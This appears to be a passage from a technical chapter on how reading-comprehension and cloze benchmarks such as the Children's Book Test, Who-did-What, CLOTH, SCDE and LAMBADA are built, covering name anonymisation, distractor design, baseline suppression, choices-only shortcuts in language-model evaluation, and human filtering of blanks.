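Several designers, including Hill and colleagues and Onishi and colleagues, decided against hiding names because they accepted background knowledge as part of reading. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2017) make the point most directly in *Dataset for the First Evaluation on Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension*, arguing that people rely on knowledge of the world whenever they read, so a test without it is artificial.

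CliCR offers some support for the idea that knowledge helps people understand a text as well as guess the answer. A medical expert and a person with little medical knowledge answered the same 100 or so questions, and the expert's F1 was nearly nine points higher. Most of that lead came from questions that require medical background, where the gap was ten points. With one person on each side, this is only an indication.

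The argument for hiding names is that a program may answer correctly from what it already knows and not from the article, as with the Berbatov question. The problem gets worse when people compare programs, because one trained on more text can score higher without reading any better. Chen and colleagues call this argument convincing, though they also list the costs of hiding names.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus Attention-based Neural Networks for Chinese Reading Comprehension*, write that the analysis by Chen and colleagues showed anonymisation to be "less useful than expected". But Chen and colleagues never compared real names with the markers that replace them. They showed that the questions need little inference once the names are hidden, which is a criticism of the questions rather than of anonymisation.

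The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. Replacing the names of people and places with markers leaves ordinary words alone. A reader of the Clarkson story still knows what a producer does and what it means to press charges, and loses only what they knew about Clarkson and the BBC in particular. That loss seems acceptable in a test of whether a program can learn something new from an article. The objection is much stronger when the hidden words are verbs, common nouns or medical terms, because the reader needs their meanings to understand the passage at all. The Children's Book Test shows large drops on verbs and nouns, as this distinction would predict.

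The 2016 paper also contains a different solution, which keeps all the words readable. Its roughly 870,000 training questions come from articles in the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily*, but two of its test sets come from children's fairy tales. One has 1,646 automatically generated questions, and the other has 1,953 that people prepared by hand. The characters are mostly animals or imaginary beings, so a program can't rely on facts about them learned from the news, or on which names belong to men and which to women in newspaper articles.

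This method changes the subject and the style together, so a program may do badly on the fairy tales either because it lacks the facts it used to rely on or because it is unused to stories about talking animals. The method also assumes that the program was trained only on the newspaper, but if it is a language model trained on the web, its training data probably includes many fairy tales.

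## Building a candidate list that does not give the answer away

Many blanks in a cloze test accept more than one word. In the invented sentence "She put the ___ back on the shelf", one reader might write "book" and another "atlas". Taylor's rule of accepting only the original word can penalize sensible guesses like these, and marking free answers by hand is slow. A candidate list solves both problems if only one of its entries fits, because no sensible choice is then marked wrong and the marker only has to compare the reader's choice with the key.

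The list also changes the reader's task from coming up with the word to picking it out from a few others, so anything that sets the right answer apart from the distractors can serve as a clue.

### Ten candidates, two of them possible

To build the candidate lists in the Children's Book Test, Hill and colleagues use software to label the words in an extract as names, common nouns, verbs or prepositions. They then remove a word from the last sentence and randomly draw nine others of the same type from the extract. Every candidate therefore occurs in the text, so a reader can't rule any out for being absent, and the shared type should keep the reader from ruling any out by grammar.

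The rule fails when an extract has too few words of the right type, as in the question about the Mr. ___ who "had exaggerated matters a little". The ten candidates are Baxter, Cropper, Esther, course, fingers, manner, objection, opinion, right and spite. Only the first three are names, and the rest are common nouns or words that the software took for nouns ("course" and "right" come from "of course" and "all right"). Someone who knows English but hasn't read the story can rule out those seven and Esther, which leaves Baxter and Cropper. Their chance of guessing correctly is therefore 50%, not the 10% that a list of ten suggests.

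Choosing between Baxter and Cropper does test reading. Esther is a new teacher, and Mr. Baxter warns her that Mr. Cropper opposed hiring her and will secretly back the boys who make trouble. Cropper then drives her home and is charming, and she feels relieved, so Baxter exaggerated. Picking the most frequent name fails, because the extract names Cropper four times and Baxter once. A list of only these two names would have tested the same understanding and made it clear that a guess has a one in two chance of being right.

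Questions with candidates that can be ruled out without reading raise the chance score for the whole test. If one name question in five had only two plausible candidates instead of ten, guessing between the plausible ones would score 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%, on name questions. A designer who finds only three names in a story can drop the question or use a list of three. Adding names from another chapter would be worse, because a reader could rule out anyone who doesn't appear in the extract.

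### One question from two news articles

In Who-did-What, Onishi and colleagues use only people named in the passage as candidate answers. In one example from their paper, the target sentence reports that Fujimori, then president of Peru, will send a delegation to the ceremony where Chile's president, Eduardo Frei, hands over power to XXX. The choices are Augusto Pinochet, Jack Straw and Ricardo Lagos.

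For each question, Who did What takes the first sentence of a random article from Gigaword, a large archive of newswire stories. News stories usually open with the main people and events, which other articles are likely to cover too. Software then finds the people named in the sentence. The sentence is used only if it names at least two, so that the question still names someone after one name is deleted. In one example, the remaining names are Fujimori and Frei.

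Next they delete the whole noun phrase containing one person's name. "President Obama met yesterday with Apple Founder Steve Jobs" becomes "President Obama met yesterday with XXX", so the reader doesn't learn that the missing person founded Apple. The same rule would have removed the "Mr." that gives Esther away. It leaves descriptions elsewhere in the sentence, which is why "the Bulgaria striker" remained in the Berbatov question. This step produced about 700,000 target sentences, from 8% of the articles in the archive.

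A search engine then looks for a second article to serve as the passage, which must mention the deleted person and have appeared within two weeks of the first. News agencies often reissue a story with small changes, and a program could find the missing name in a near-copy by matching strings. Onishi and colleagues reject any article in which a sentence shares more than 78% of its words with the question, or repeats the five words to the left or right of the blank. A sentence sharing 70% of its words can still pass, so matching remains possible, though less often by simple copying.

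Finally, they list every person in the passage except those the question already names, so Frei is not a choice for the Chilean question even though its passage mentions him. This prevents networks from raising their scores by eliminating names that appear in the question, as they did on CNN. They also drop "Obama" if "Barack Obama" is on the list, and discard the question if the answer is "Clinton" and the passage mentions both Bill and Hillary Clinton. A list must have two to five names, partly because sports reports with tables of results would otherwise produce very long lists.

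In the printed lines, Pinochet is named first and most often, so picking the first or most frequent name gives the wrong answer. The reader has to connect the passage's description of Lagos as president-elect with the handover in the question.

### Deleting what simple methods can solve

Onishi and colleagues then ran four baselines on the questions. One chooses the person the passage mentions first, and another chooses the person it mentions most often. A third fills the blank using a 5-gram language model trained on Gigaword, excluding articles that closely resemble a question. The fourth, the unigram baseline, picks the most common surname on the candidate list without using the passage or the question.

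All four baselines beat the chance score of 32%, so Onishi and colleagues deleted questions until none of the four did noticeably better than chance, a method called *baseline suppression*.

| Baseline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First person in the passage | 60% | 32% |
| Most frequent person in the passage | 61% | 33% |
| 5-gram model | 53% | 33% |
| Most common surname (unigram) | 43% | 32% |

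Deleting every question that a baseline solves would make the baseline score zero, and a program could then rule out whichever candidate the baseline picks, as happened with BIOMRC. Suppression avoids this by keeping some of the solved questions.

Suppose a baseline solves 60 of 100 questions, and its accuracy must be cut to 32% or less. The designer can keep the 40 questions it misses and at most 18 of those it solves, which leaves 58 questions and an accuracy of 31%. Keeping one more solved question would raise the accuracy to just over 32%.

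With several baselines, the same question may count against more than one of them. Onishi and colleagues sort the questions into groups according to which baselines solve them. Four baselines give 2⁴ = 16 groups, from "solved by none" to "solved by all". For each group *C*, let |*T*(*C*)| be its number of questions and α(*C*) the share to keep, between 0 and 1. They choose the shares that keep the most questions,

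maximise *N* = Σ α(*C*) |*T*(*C*)|, summing over all groups,

while every baseline *i* stays within a limit *k*, which they set to the chance score:

(Σ α(*C*) |*T*(*C*)|, summing over the groups that baseline *i* solves) / *N* ≤ *k*

Multiplying both sides by *N* makes every condition linear in the shares, so standard software can solve the problem quickly even for a very large set of questions.

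Here is an invented case with two baselines that solve 60 questions each, with the same limit of 32%.

| Who solves the question | Before | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Both baselines | 45 | 3 |
| Only the first | 15 | 15 |
| Only the second | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 25 | 25 |
| All | 100 | 58 |

Each baseline now solves 18 of 58 questions, the same as with one baseline. All the deleted questions are ones that both baselines solve, because removing one of those lowers both scores at once. Adding a second baseline therefore requires no extra deletions here.

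In the real dataset, suppression removed 49.9% of the questions. Suppressing the most-frequent-person baseline alone would have removed most of these. That baseline missed 39% of the questions, and for those to make up 67% of the final set, at most 58% of the original set can remain. The other three baselines together removed only about eight percentage points more. A builder who can accept losing 42% of the questions to one strong baseline can probably add several more baselines.

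Onishi (2020), in *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension*, gives a second reason for the deletions, which is that questions solvable by counting and matching are poor training material because programs easily learn to count and match from them. The evidence for this is mixed. Onishi and colleagues released a "relaxed" training set with weaker suppression and about 186,000 questions instead of 128,000. The four neural networks trained on it scored one to three points higher on the fully suppressed test, so the extra questions helped more than their shortcuts hurt.

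### What the four baselines miss

Suppression only controls the methods the designer lists. Onishi and colleagues also evaluated other methods, which they had not suppressed, on the finished Who-did-What test set, where random guessing gets 32% of questions right.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word overlap between the completed question and a passage sentence | 47% |
| Sliding window and word distance combined | 51% |
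| Classifier with hand-built linguistic features | 52% |
| Attentive Reader | 55% |
| Attention Sum Reader | 59% |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 60% |
| Stanford Reader | 65% |
| People (100 questions) | 84% |

The word-overlap method fills the blank with each candidate and finds the passage sentence that shares the most words with the result. It beats chance by 15 points without identifying who did what. Onishi and colleagues could have added it to the suppressed baselines, and Onishi's thesis notes that a designer can substitute other baselines, but no list will include every method.

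Suppression also limits how well each baseline does alone, but not how well they do in combination. In the invented case above, the two baselines are both right on three of the remaining questions and both wrong on 25. If they pick the same wrong person in half of those 25, a person chosen by both is right only about one time in five. Chance is one in three with three names on the list, so a trained network could beat it by learning to avoid that person. The published scores don't show whether this happens in Who-did-What. Training a network on the passages and lists with no usable question would test for it, and is a stricter check than any of the four baselines.

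The limit is also an average over lists of different lengths, so a baseline could stay within it while scoring above chance on the five-name lists and below chance on the two-name lists. A program could exploit both patterns.

Finally, a baseline can be too weak to detect the shortcut it represents. Suppressing the 5-gram model does not stop a language model trained on text about Chilean politics from naming Frei's successor without the passage.

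Onishi and colleagues present the gap between people and programs as evidence that their test requires deeper understanding than CNN, where the best network they list, at 74%, had almost reached the 75% that Chen and colleagues thought possible. The comparison is reasonable, but lucky guesses hide some of the gap. Ignoring shortcuts and correcting for the 32% chance score, the Stanford Reader answered about 49% of the questions without guessing, and people about 76%. The human score comes from only 100 questions and two annotators, so before the correction it could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 90%. Onishi and colleagues attribute most of the human errors to software mistakes in recognising names and parsing sentences.

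### Distractors written by teachers

Teachers who write cloze exams choose wrong answers that a weak reader would find tempting. *Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2017) presents CLOTH, a dataset of 99,433 teacher-written questions from English exams for Chinese middle and high schools. Each blank has four options, and unless the question tests grammar, all four normally complete the sentence grammatically.

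One passage is about Nancy, who finds a bunch of ___ on her desk on her first day as a secretary. The options are keys, grapes, flowers and bananas, and all four come in bunches. In the next sentence they are fresh, which rules out the keys. The reader learns the answer only later, when Nancy looks for a vase and wonders who sent her flowers. By contrast, a reader could reject "fingers" as the word after "Mr." without reading the rest of the passage.

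*SCDE* (2020), by Kong, Gangal and Hovy, also uses Chinese school exams but removes whole sentences. A typical passage has five blanks and a list of seven sentences, two of which are distractors that fit none of the blanks. Because the blanks share one list, a program that could recognise the teachers' distractors by their style would still have to put the other five sentences in the right places. The chance of filling all five blanks correctly at random is one in 2,520 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3).

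A shared list still allows answers by elimination, because each sentence fits only one blank. In a test by Kong and colleagues, a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model from Google, got 66.6% of the blanks right when it filled them from left to right and 71.7% when it scored every possible arrangement and chose the best. Some of that gain is good reading, since people also revise an earlier answer to fit a later blank.

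| Test | Source of the wrong answers | Chance | People | Best model in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names (2015) | Random words from the story | 10% | 81.6% | 66.6% |
| Who-did-What (2016) | Other people in the article | 32% | 84% | 65% |
| CLOTH (2017) | Teachers | 25% | 85.9% | 70.7% |
| SCDE (2020) | Teachers | about 15% | 87.1% | 71.7% |

People outscore the models by 15 to 19 points on all four tests, so the gap alone doesn't show that teachers write better candidate lists. But the Children's Book Test score comes from a network trained on 98 books, while BERT, the model tested on the teachers' lists, had learned from far more text. The teachers' lists therefore kept a similar gap against a much stronger model.

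Both groups also compared the two kinds of distractor. Xie and colleagues trained the same type of network on teachers' questions and on questions with random blanks and random options, then tested each network on the kind of question it was trained on. Accuracy was 48.4% on the teachers' questions and 81.5% on the random ones. The gap overstates the effect of the teachers' wrong options, because the teachers also chose the blanks. The random options were also cruder than those of the Children's Book Test, since they came from the whole vocabulary and didn't have to match the answer's word type.

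The experiment by Kong and colleagues is cleaner because it changes only the distractors. They replaced the teachers' wrong sentences in the test set with random sentences from other passages, and BERT's score rose from 71.7% to 77.9%. With no distractors at all, it rose to 80.9%. The teachers' sentences thus lowered the score by about nine points, and the random ones by three. BERT filled every blank correctly in 29.9% of passages with the teachers' distractors and in 50.9% with random ones.

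They then checked whether the distractors had a recognisable style by training BERT to pick them out without seeing the passage. Its F1 score was 38%, which probably means it learned nothing useful. About 1.8 of the 6.8 sentences on an average list are distractors, so a program that called every sentence a distractor would score roughly 42%.

Good distractors can't make a question require the whole passage if the words near the blank are enough to answer it. When Xie and colleagues showed people a single sentence from each CLOTH passage, with the blank and its options, they chose correctly 71.3% of the time, versus 85.9% when they had the whole passage. The researchers classified only about 22% of the questions as needing information from beyond the sentence.

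### When a language model sees only the options

The unigram baseline in Who-did-What was an early test of how much a candidate list gives away on its own. It used only the candidate names and scored 43%, where chance was 32%. Since 2024, researchers have run the same kind of test with large language models, mostly on exams of knowledge and common sense. These exams are not cloze tests, but their answer lists serve the same purpose.

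In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. The highest score was 58.5%, compared with 25% for chance, on HellaSwag, which asks how a described scene continues. HellaSwag was also the only one of the three in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so right and wrong answers may differ in style.

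To find out how the models did it, the researchers also gave them the question with four identical copies of the right answer. Only a model that had memorised the answer letter could succeed, and none did much better than the baseline. In another test, models judged each option separately. On two of the benchmarks, they did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests they were comparing the options.

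Training makes a model much better at guessing the answer from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without the question. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 23% when they only prompted it. MMLU-Pro was made from MMLU, an older test with four options, partly by having a language model write more distractors. The extra distractors lowered chance from 25% to 10%, but the score from options alone rose slightly, from 39% to 41%.

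They also tested GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to reduce such shortcuts. Prompted models did worse on it without the question, as intended, but the trained model scored 93%, compared with 87% on the original. The selection had removed the clues that prompted models used, but the remaining questions were even easier for a model that had learned the pattern.

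### Filtering against one model

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) ran the closest modern counterpart to baseline suppression, using a published set of 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and two of the options are carrying out "minor" everyday transactions and carrying out "various" everyday transactions. Someone who knows the law code can recognise the first as real legal wording without reading the question.

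Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, each set of options eight times in random orders, without the question. He rejected any item that Haiku answered correctly at least five times, which guessing would achieve on fewer than 3% of items. Haiku got 1,419 items right all eight times, while guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one. The filter kept 8,128 items (67.8%), and Haiku scored 20.4% on them from the options alone.

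Without seeing the questions, stronger models still answered about half of the items that had passed the Haiku filter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. Most of the other models stayed close to chance, so the filter had some value. It also identified items that leak answers to models in general, since 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% on the items it rejected.

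In Ovcharov's results, models often favoured one position on the list. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered A 92% of the time, and because the right answer was at A in 29% of the items, it scored 29.2% without using the options' content. Ovcharov subtracted the score that each model's position preference would produce by itself, and GPT-5.6 still had 26.5 points left. Anyone who repeats the experiment can shuffle the options to remove the advantage of a favourite position, but shuffling doesn't hide content that gives the answer away.

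Scores below chance are also a problem. Haiku's 20.4% means that the items left after filtering tend to include a distractor it prefers. Other models often share its preferences, so the filter makes the test harder for them for reasons unrelated to law. Ovcharov also tried rewriting the distractors, which lowered the score to 16.8%. A program can exploit a score below chance by avoiding whichever answer looks most plausible. Who-did-What handled this better by stopping at chance.

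*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flags an item if at least two of three strong models answer it without seeing the question. Flags from a single model were noisier. Using several models should reduce the influence of any one model's preferences, but a stronger model released later may still answer items that these models couldn't.

### How much of this applies to a cloze list

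A model that scores well from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 questions to test this and found no sign that any of 12 models relied on such shortcuts when they saw the full question. That is reassuring about rankings, but it doesn't help in interpreting a particular score, because a model that can answer from the options alone gets the same mark whether or not it uses the question.

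Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that answering correctly without the question is not always a flaw. They read the reasoning models wrote when given only the answer options. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Often, though, the model recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or tried to infer the missing question. When models tried to infer the question on a school science test and answered correctly, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time.

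Working out an answer from the options alone may well count as knowing science in a science exam, but it doesn't count as reading in a reading test. A program that cleverly works out the missing sentence from four options has still learned nothing from the passage.

The same researchers show how to repair a list in which the correct answer is the odd one out. One question asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, as the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle. Guides for exam writers have long advised making options alike in content, and a list that puts the name "Baxter" among "fingers" and "spite" breaks that rule.

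Cloze lists have an advantage over the usual exam options because their candidates can be made meaningless without the passage. Ovcharov found no leak in the four-option questions of LEXam, a set of law exams, because options like "i and iii" mean nothing without the statements in the question. Entity markers such as ent5, ent6 and ent7 are likewise meaningless without the article. A list of real names gives away more, and a list of verbs or whole sentences more still. Drawing all the candidates from the passage, as the Children's Book Test and Who-did-What do, also avoids the HellaSwag problem of right and wrong answers written by different authors.

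A benchmark builder can also drop the candidate list. Chandak and colleagues propose letting the model answer freely and having a second model check whether the answer means the same as the reference. On a set of mathematics problems, even a very small checking model agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker (0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), while multiple-choice marking of the same problems scored 0.26. But many questions need their options. Of 800 MMLU-Pro questions already filtered for this purpose, Chandak and colleagues found only 493 that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer.

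Open cloze questions would be hard to grade when the missing word is a verb or common noun, because several words may fit. Names are easier to grade, but a candidate list matters less for them, because a program can compile its own from the people in the passage.

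## Choosing a blank that its own sentence cannot fill

People could answer most CLOTH questions from a single sentence, even though teachers wrote the options. When a blank's own sentence gives the answer, the designer can fix this by removing a different word. Some kinds of words depend on the wider text much more than others, and the designer can also test each blank on people before keeping it.

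### Names need the story and prepositions do not

Hill and colleagues measured how much the story matters for each kind of word in the Children's Book Test. They gave 15 native English speakers a random tenth of the test questions. Some saw only the target sentence, and others also saw the passage. The table compares their scores with those of two language models, a 5-gram model and an LSTM, which is a neural network that processes text word by word and keeps a running summary.

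| Word removed | People, sentence only | People, with passage | 5-gram model, sentence only | LSTM, sentence only | LSTM, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 52.0% | 81.6% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 41.8% |
| Common nouns | 64.4% | 81.6% | 54.4% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Verbs | 71.6% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Prepositions | 67.6% | 70.8% | 76.8% | 80.2% | 79.1% |

Having the passage raised people's scores by almost 30 points on names, 17 on common nouns, 11 on verbs and only three on prepositions. Each human score is based on about 250 answers, so the three-point gain could be chance. The pattern still makes sense. Nothing earlier in the story is likely to change the preposition in an invented sentence like "He slipped the letter ___ his pocket", but the answer in "___ slipped the letter into his pocket" depends on who is in the room.

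The LSTM beat people who saw the same single sentence by 10 points on verbs and 13 on prepositions. On prepositions it even beat people who had read the passage. Hill and colleagues suspect that several of the candidate prepositions often fit and that people sometimes prefer a rarer one than the book's author did. For verbs, they suggest that the models had learned which verbs are common in children's books, whereas people drew on every kind of English they knew. They concede that the comparison might have been fairer if the volunteers had first read the 98 training books.

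Seeing the passage raised the LSTM's score by at most two points on any kind of word, so its 81% on verbs mostly reflects its knowledge of English sentences. The network that did best on names scored only 69% on verbs, even though it was built to use the story.

A designer could respond by blanking out only names and common nouns. That helps, but people still filled 52% of the name blanks correctly without the story, compared with 10% for random picking. Poor candidate lists, like the one that put "fingers" among the names, explain part of this. Paperno and colleagues also point out that in about a fifth of cases people could not find the word even with the whole extract. Hill and colleagues had chosen blanks only by word type. For LAMBADA, Paperno and colleagues checked that people could fill each blank after reading the whole passage but not from its sentence alone.

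### How a LAMBADA item gets through

Paperno and colleagues took the passages from BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, because facts about the characters were unlikely to appear in a program's other training data, as they might for news or famous fiction. That stopped being true once developers began training language models on BookCorpus itself. After removing duplicates and potentially offensive material, they had 5,325 novels containing 465 million words. They set aside half of the novels for training and drew the test items from the other half, so that no program would be trained on other chapters of a test novel.

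An item consists of a target sentence and the sentences just before it. The builders took as many whole sentences as they needed to reach 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks), an average of 4.6 sentences. The blank is always the last word of the target sentence, because people find it more natural to finish a sentence than to fill a gap in the middle.

In one item, the narrator remembers that a man called Preston was the last to wear a set of chains, dreads what they will make her feel, and begs not to be put in them. In the target sentence, Sergei is surprised by her raspy "please", "but he put down the ___". A reader who saw only this sentence could fill the blank with "gun", "phone" or "suitcase". The passage makes it clear that the answer is "chains".

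Paperno and colleagues first filtered the items automatically. They used four language models to estimate the probability of the missing word and discarded the item if any of the four gave it 0.00175 or more. One model was a ready-made neural network, and the others were a 4-gram model and two neural networks trained on BookCorpus. The threshold is about one chance in 571, and a model's most probable word nearly always gets far more than that. The filter therefore removed items whose missing word was any model's top prediction, along with many where a model gave the word only a small probability.

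The remaining passages went to paid volunteers on CrowdFlower, a website for small online jobs, in three steps:

1. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word. A wrong guess ended the item.
2. A second person did the same.
3. Up to ten more people saw only the target sentence and had three guesses each. A single correct guess ended the item.

Nobody saw the same item both with and without its passage. Only the original word counted as correct, as in Taylor's tests. Paperno and colleagues considered accepting synonyms but decided they could not afford the extra raters needed to judge which other words fit, since more than 200,000 passages entered step 1.

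Step 1 removed 84–86% of those passages, step 2 another 6–7%, and step 3 another 3–5%. About one passage in 25 survived, which left 10,022 items, 4,869 for development and 5,153 for testing. Each item kept cost $1.24 on average, or about $12,400 for the whole set. A judgement in step 1 cost 2.2 cents, so guessing the 25 passages behind each finished item cost 55 cents. Other orders of the steps cost more.

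The second person missed about four in ten of the words the first had guessed, so a single reader's success was often luck or unusual skill. Of the blanks that both readers filled, about half were then filled by someone who saw only the sentence. Without step 3, such blanks would have made up about half of LAMBADA, even after four language models had screened them.

### What ten failures guarantee

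Suppose that a share *p* of people would find a particular word within three guesses, given only its sentence. If the ten people in step 3 guess independently, all of them fail with probability

(1 − *p*)¹⁰

| Share of people who could guess the word | Chance that the item survives step 3 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Step 3 almost certainly catches a blank that half of all readers could fill, but it misses about one in three of those that a tenth of readers could fill. So ten failures on a single item don't prove that its sentence is uninformative.

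The guarantee for the whole set is stronger. The chance that ten people fail and an eleventh succeeds is *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰, which peaks at 3.5% when *p* is one in eleven. So out of every 100 items that enter step 3, on average at most 3.5 would pass and then be filled by an eleventh person. About half of the items that entered step 3 passed, so a new person with three guesses could fill at most about 7% of LAMBADA's blanks from the target sentence alone. In the Children's Book Test, people filled 52% of the name blanks from the sentence alone, though they had a list of ten to choose from.

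The 7% applies to people like those who did the guessing, not to programs, which can be better than people at predicting a word from its sentence, as the LSTM was with verbs and prepositions. The only protection against programs is the automatic filter, which uses a 4-gram model and some small neural networks from 2016, and these are poor substitutes for a modern language model.

### What the filter selects

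To be included in LAMBADA, a word must be hard to guess from its own sentence, yet two people who read the whole passage must both guess it exactly. Few words meet both conditions, and the selection favors words that have already appeared in the passage. The missing word, or another form of it, occurs earlier in the text in more than 80% of LAMBADA items, compared with under 15% of the passages that entered step 1.

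Proper nouns make up 48% of the answers, common nouns 37%, verbs 7.7% and pronouns only 0.3%. Names work well because the blank holds a single word. "The old man" won't fit, so where the sentence calls for a person, the reader needs a name, and the passage contains only a few. Verbs and adverbs tend to be either easy to guess from the sentence alone, like "ask", "call", "now" or "too", or hard to guess even with the passage, like "innocently". Likewise, the story improved human scores on the Children's Book Test most for names and nouns.

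About 16% of the items have an answer that isn't in the passage, and these are often the more interesting ones. In one, the narrator enjoys a breakfast of buttered toast, fresh fruit and cold water under a tree, which almost makes up for the lack of ___ ("coffee"). In another, people have been travelling on an icy road for an hour, and Jack is happy to do all of the ___ ("driving"). Paperno and colleagues checked by hand that every answer that is a name occurs in the passage.

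LAMBADA has no candidate list, but its filter in effect creates one. Anyone who knows how the builders chose the items can pick from the few dozen words in the passage instead of the whole English vocabulary.

None of the five language models that Paperno and colleagues tested on the filtered passages scored above 0.1%, far below the 7.3% for guessing a random capitalised word from the passage. To check that the models were competent, the researchers also built a control set of 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels. On that set, the LSTM predicted the last word correctly 21.9% of the time and the n-gram model 19.1%.

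The fall from 21.9% to zero reflects the automatic filter as well as the importance of the passage. The filter had removed every word that four similar models rated at all likely, so models of that kind were bound to fail, as Paperno and colleagues acknowledge. A more informative result came from adding a *cache*, which raises the probability of recent words, to the n-gram model. Accuracy stayed at 0.1%, but the correct word's median rank improved from 993rd to 87th.

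*Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) reports a strong improvement from adding a cache to a neural model. The best weight for the cache differed between LAMBADA and the control set, because the answer appears in the passage for more than 83% of LAMBADA's development items but only 14% of control items. A model tuned to copy words from the passage fits the way LAMBADA's items were selected, and it gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

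### Choosing from the words on the page

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017) used this property in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*. They treated LAMBADA as a test like CNN/Daily Mail, with the earlier sentences as the passage and its words as the candidate answers. They collected 1.6 million training examples from BookCorpus by looking for passages whose final word had appeared earlier in the passage.

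| Method | LAMBADA test | Control set |
|---|---|---|
| Random word from the passage, ignoring common function words | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| Most frequent such word | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| LSTM language model, any word allowed (2016) | 0% | 21.9% |
| LSTM language model, passage words only | 9.2% | 2.4% |
| Stanford Reader | 21.7% | 7.0% |
| Attention Sum Reader | 41.4% | 8.5% |
| Gated-Attention Reader with added features | 49.0% | 9.3% |
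| One person | 86% (100 items) | 36% (100 items) |

Picking at random does as well as it would on an ordinary test with 18 candidates. Restricting an LSTM's answers to words in the passage raised its score from 0 to 9.2%. The LSTM still predicted words in the same way, but it no longer gave answers that the filter had made unlikely. Choosing the most frequent word scores 11.7%, so the reader that reached 49% must be doing much more than counting.

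The best system could not have scored much above 80%, because it could not answer items whose answer does not appear in the passage. On the control set, where it could have scored at most 14%, it did well below the 2016 language models. Chu and colleagues therefore say they have not solved the general problem of predicting words.

They also made the only direct estimate of how well people do on the finished test. One of them, a native English speaker, guessed the last word of 100 development items and got 86 right. Two people had already guessed every item correctly when the test was built, but that doesn't guarantee a score near 100%, because an item can pass steps 1 and 2 when two readers are lucky. If half of all readers would guess a word, its item still has a one in four chance of passing, and a third reader will then miss it half the time. With only 100 items, the annotator's true accuracy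 could be anywhere from about 78% to 91%. The annotator did much better when the answer was in the passage (79 of 87) than when it wasn't (7 of 13).

The same person noted which skills each of the 100 items required. Some items required more than one, so the counts add up to more than 100.

| What the item requires | Items | Best reader | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blank is clearly a name, and the passage has only one | 9 | 89% | 100% |
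| Keeping track of who is speaking | 19 | 84% | 100% |
| Matching a simple reference to something mentioned | 18 | 56% | 72% |
| One inference, such as that someone who leaves Y to look for Z is not looking for Y | 16 | 50% | 88% |
| A link between events or lines of dialogue | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Working out what a pronoun or similar expression refers to | 21 | 38% | 90% |
| Outside knowledge | 24 | 21% | 88% |
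| All items | 100 | 55% | 86% |

The reader scored close to the person on items with one obvious name and on those that require only tracking who is speaking. In LAMBADA, 71% of the passages contain direct speech, compared with 61% before human filtering. A program can solve many dialogue items by detecting that two people take turns speaking. But at most 28 of the 100 items are of these two easy kinds, and the reader did badly on most of the others.

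Outside knowledge matters in nearly a quarter of the items, even though the novels were unpublished. One item depends on knowing that an explosion makes a noise. Using obscure books, like using entity markers, keeps out facts about particular people but not general knowledge of the world.

### What a system knows about the last word

After 2017, scores rose because systems became better at reading and because researchers found ways to give them more information about the answer. The two effects are hard to separate.

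A design tested in *Universal Transformers* (2018) scored 19% on LAMBADA when it had to predict the word as a language model and 56% when it chose a word from the passage. The following year, OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), reached 52.66% without being limited to words from the passage and without any training on the task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) reports that the mistakes its researchers examined were mostly reasonable continuations of the sentence that could not have been its last word. GPT-2 had no information that the sentence was about to end. To approximate this information, the researchers forbade *stop words*, very common words such as "the" and "of", which raised the score to 63.24%.

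*Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (2022) separates several kinds of help, using the first 500 test items and the same GPT-2 model.

| Rule for the answer | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Smallest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any single word | 41.6% | 27% |
| Any word that occurs in the passage | 56.6% | 43% |
| Any word after which the text ends | 65% | 46.4% |
| Any word after which the text ends, except stop words | 71% | 52.2% |

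In one item, the missing last word of "I can make it there on my own, but ___" is "Shane". When the model could answer only with words from the passage, it chose "I", which starts a new clause. When its answer had to end the text, it chose "thanks", which is wrong but finishes the sentence. For the larger model, requiring an ending added 23 points, while limiting answers to words from the passage added 15. Telling a model that the missing word is the last one seems legitimate, since the people in steps 1 and 2 also knew they were guessing a final word.

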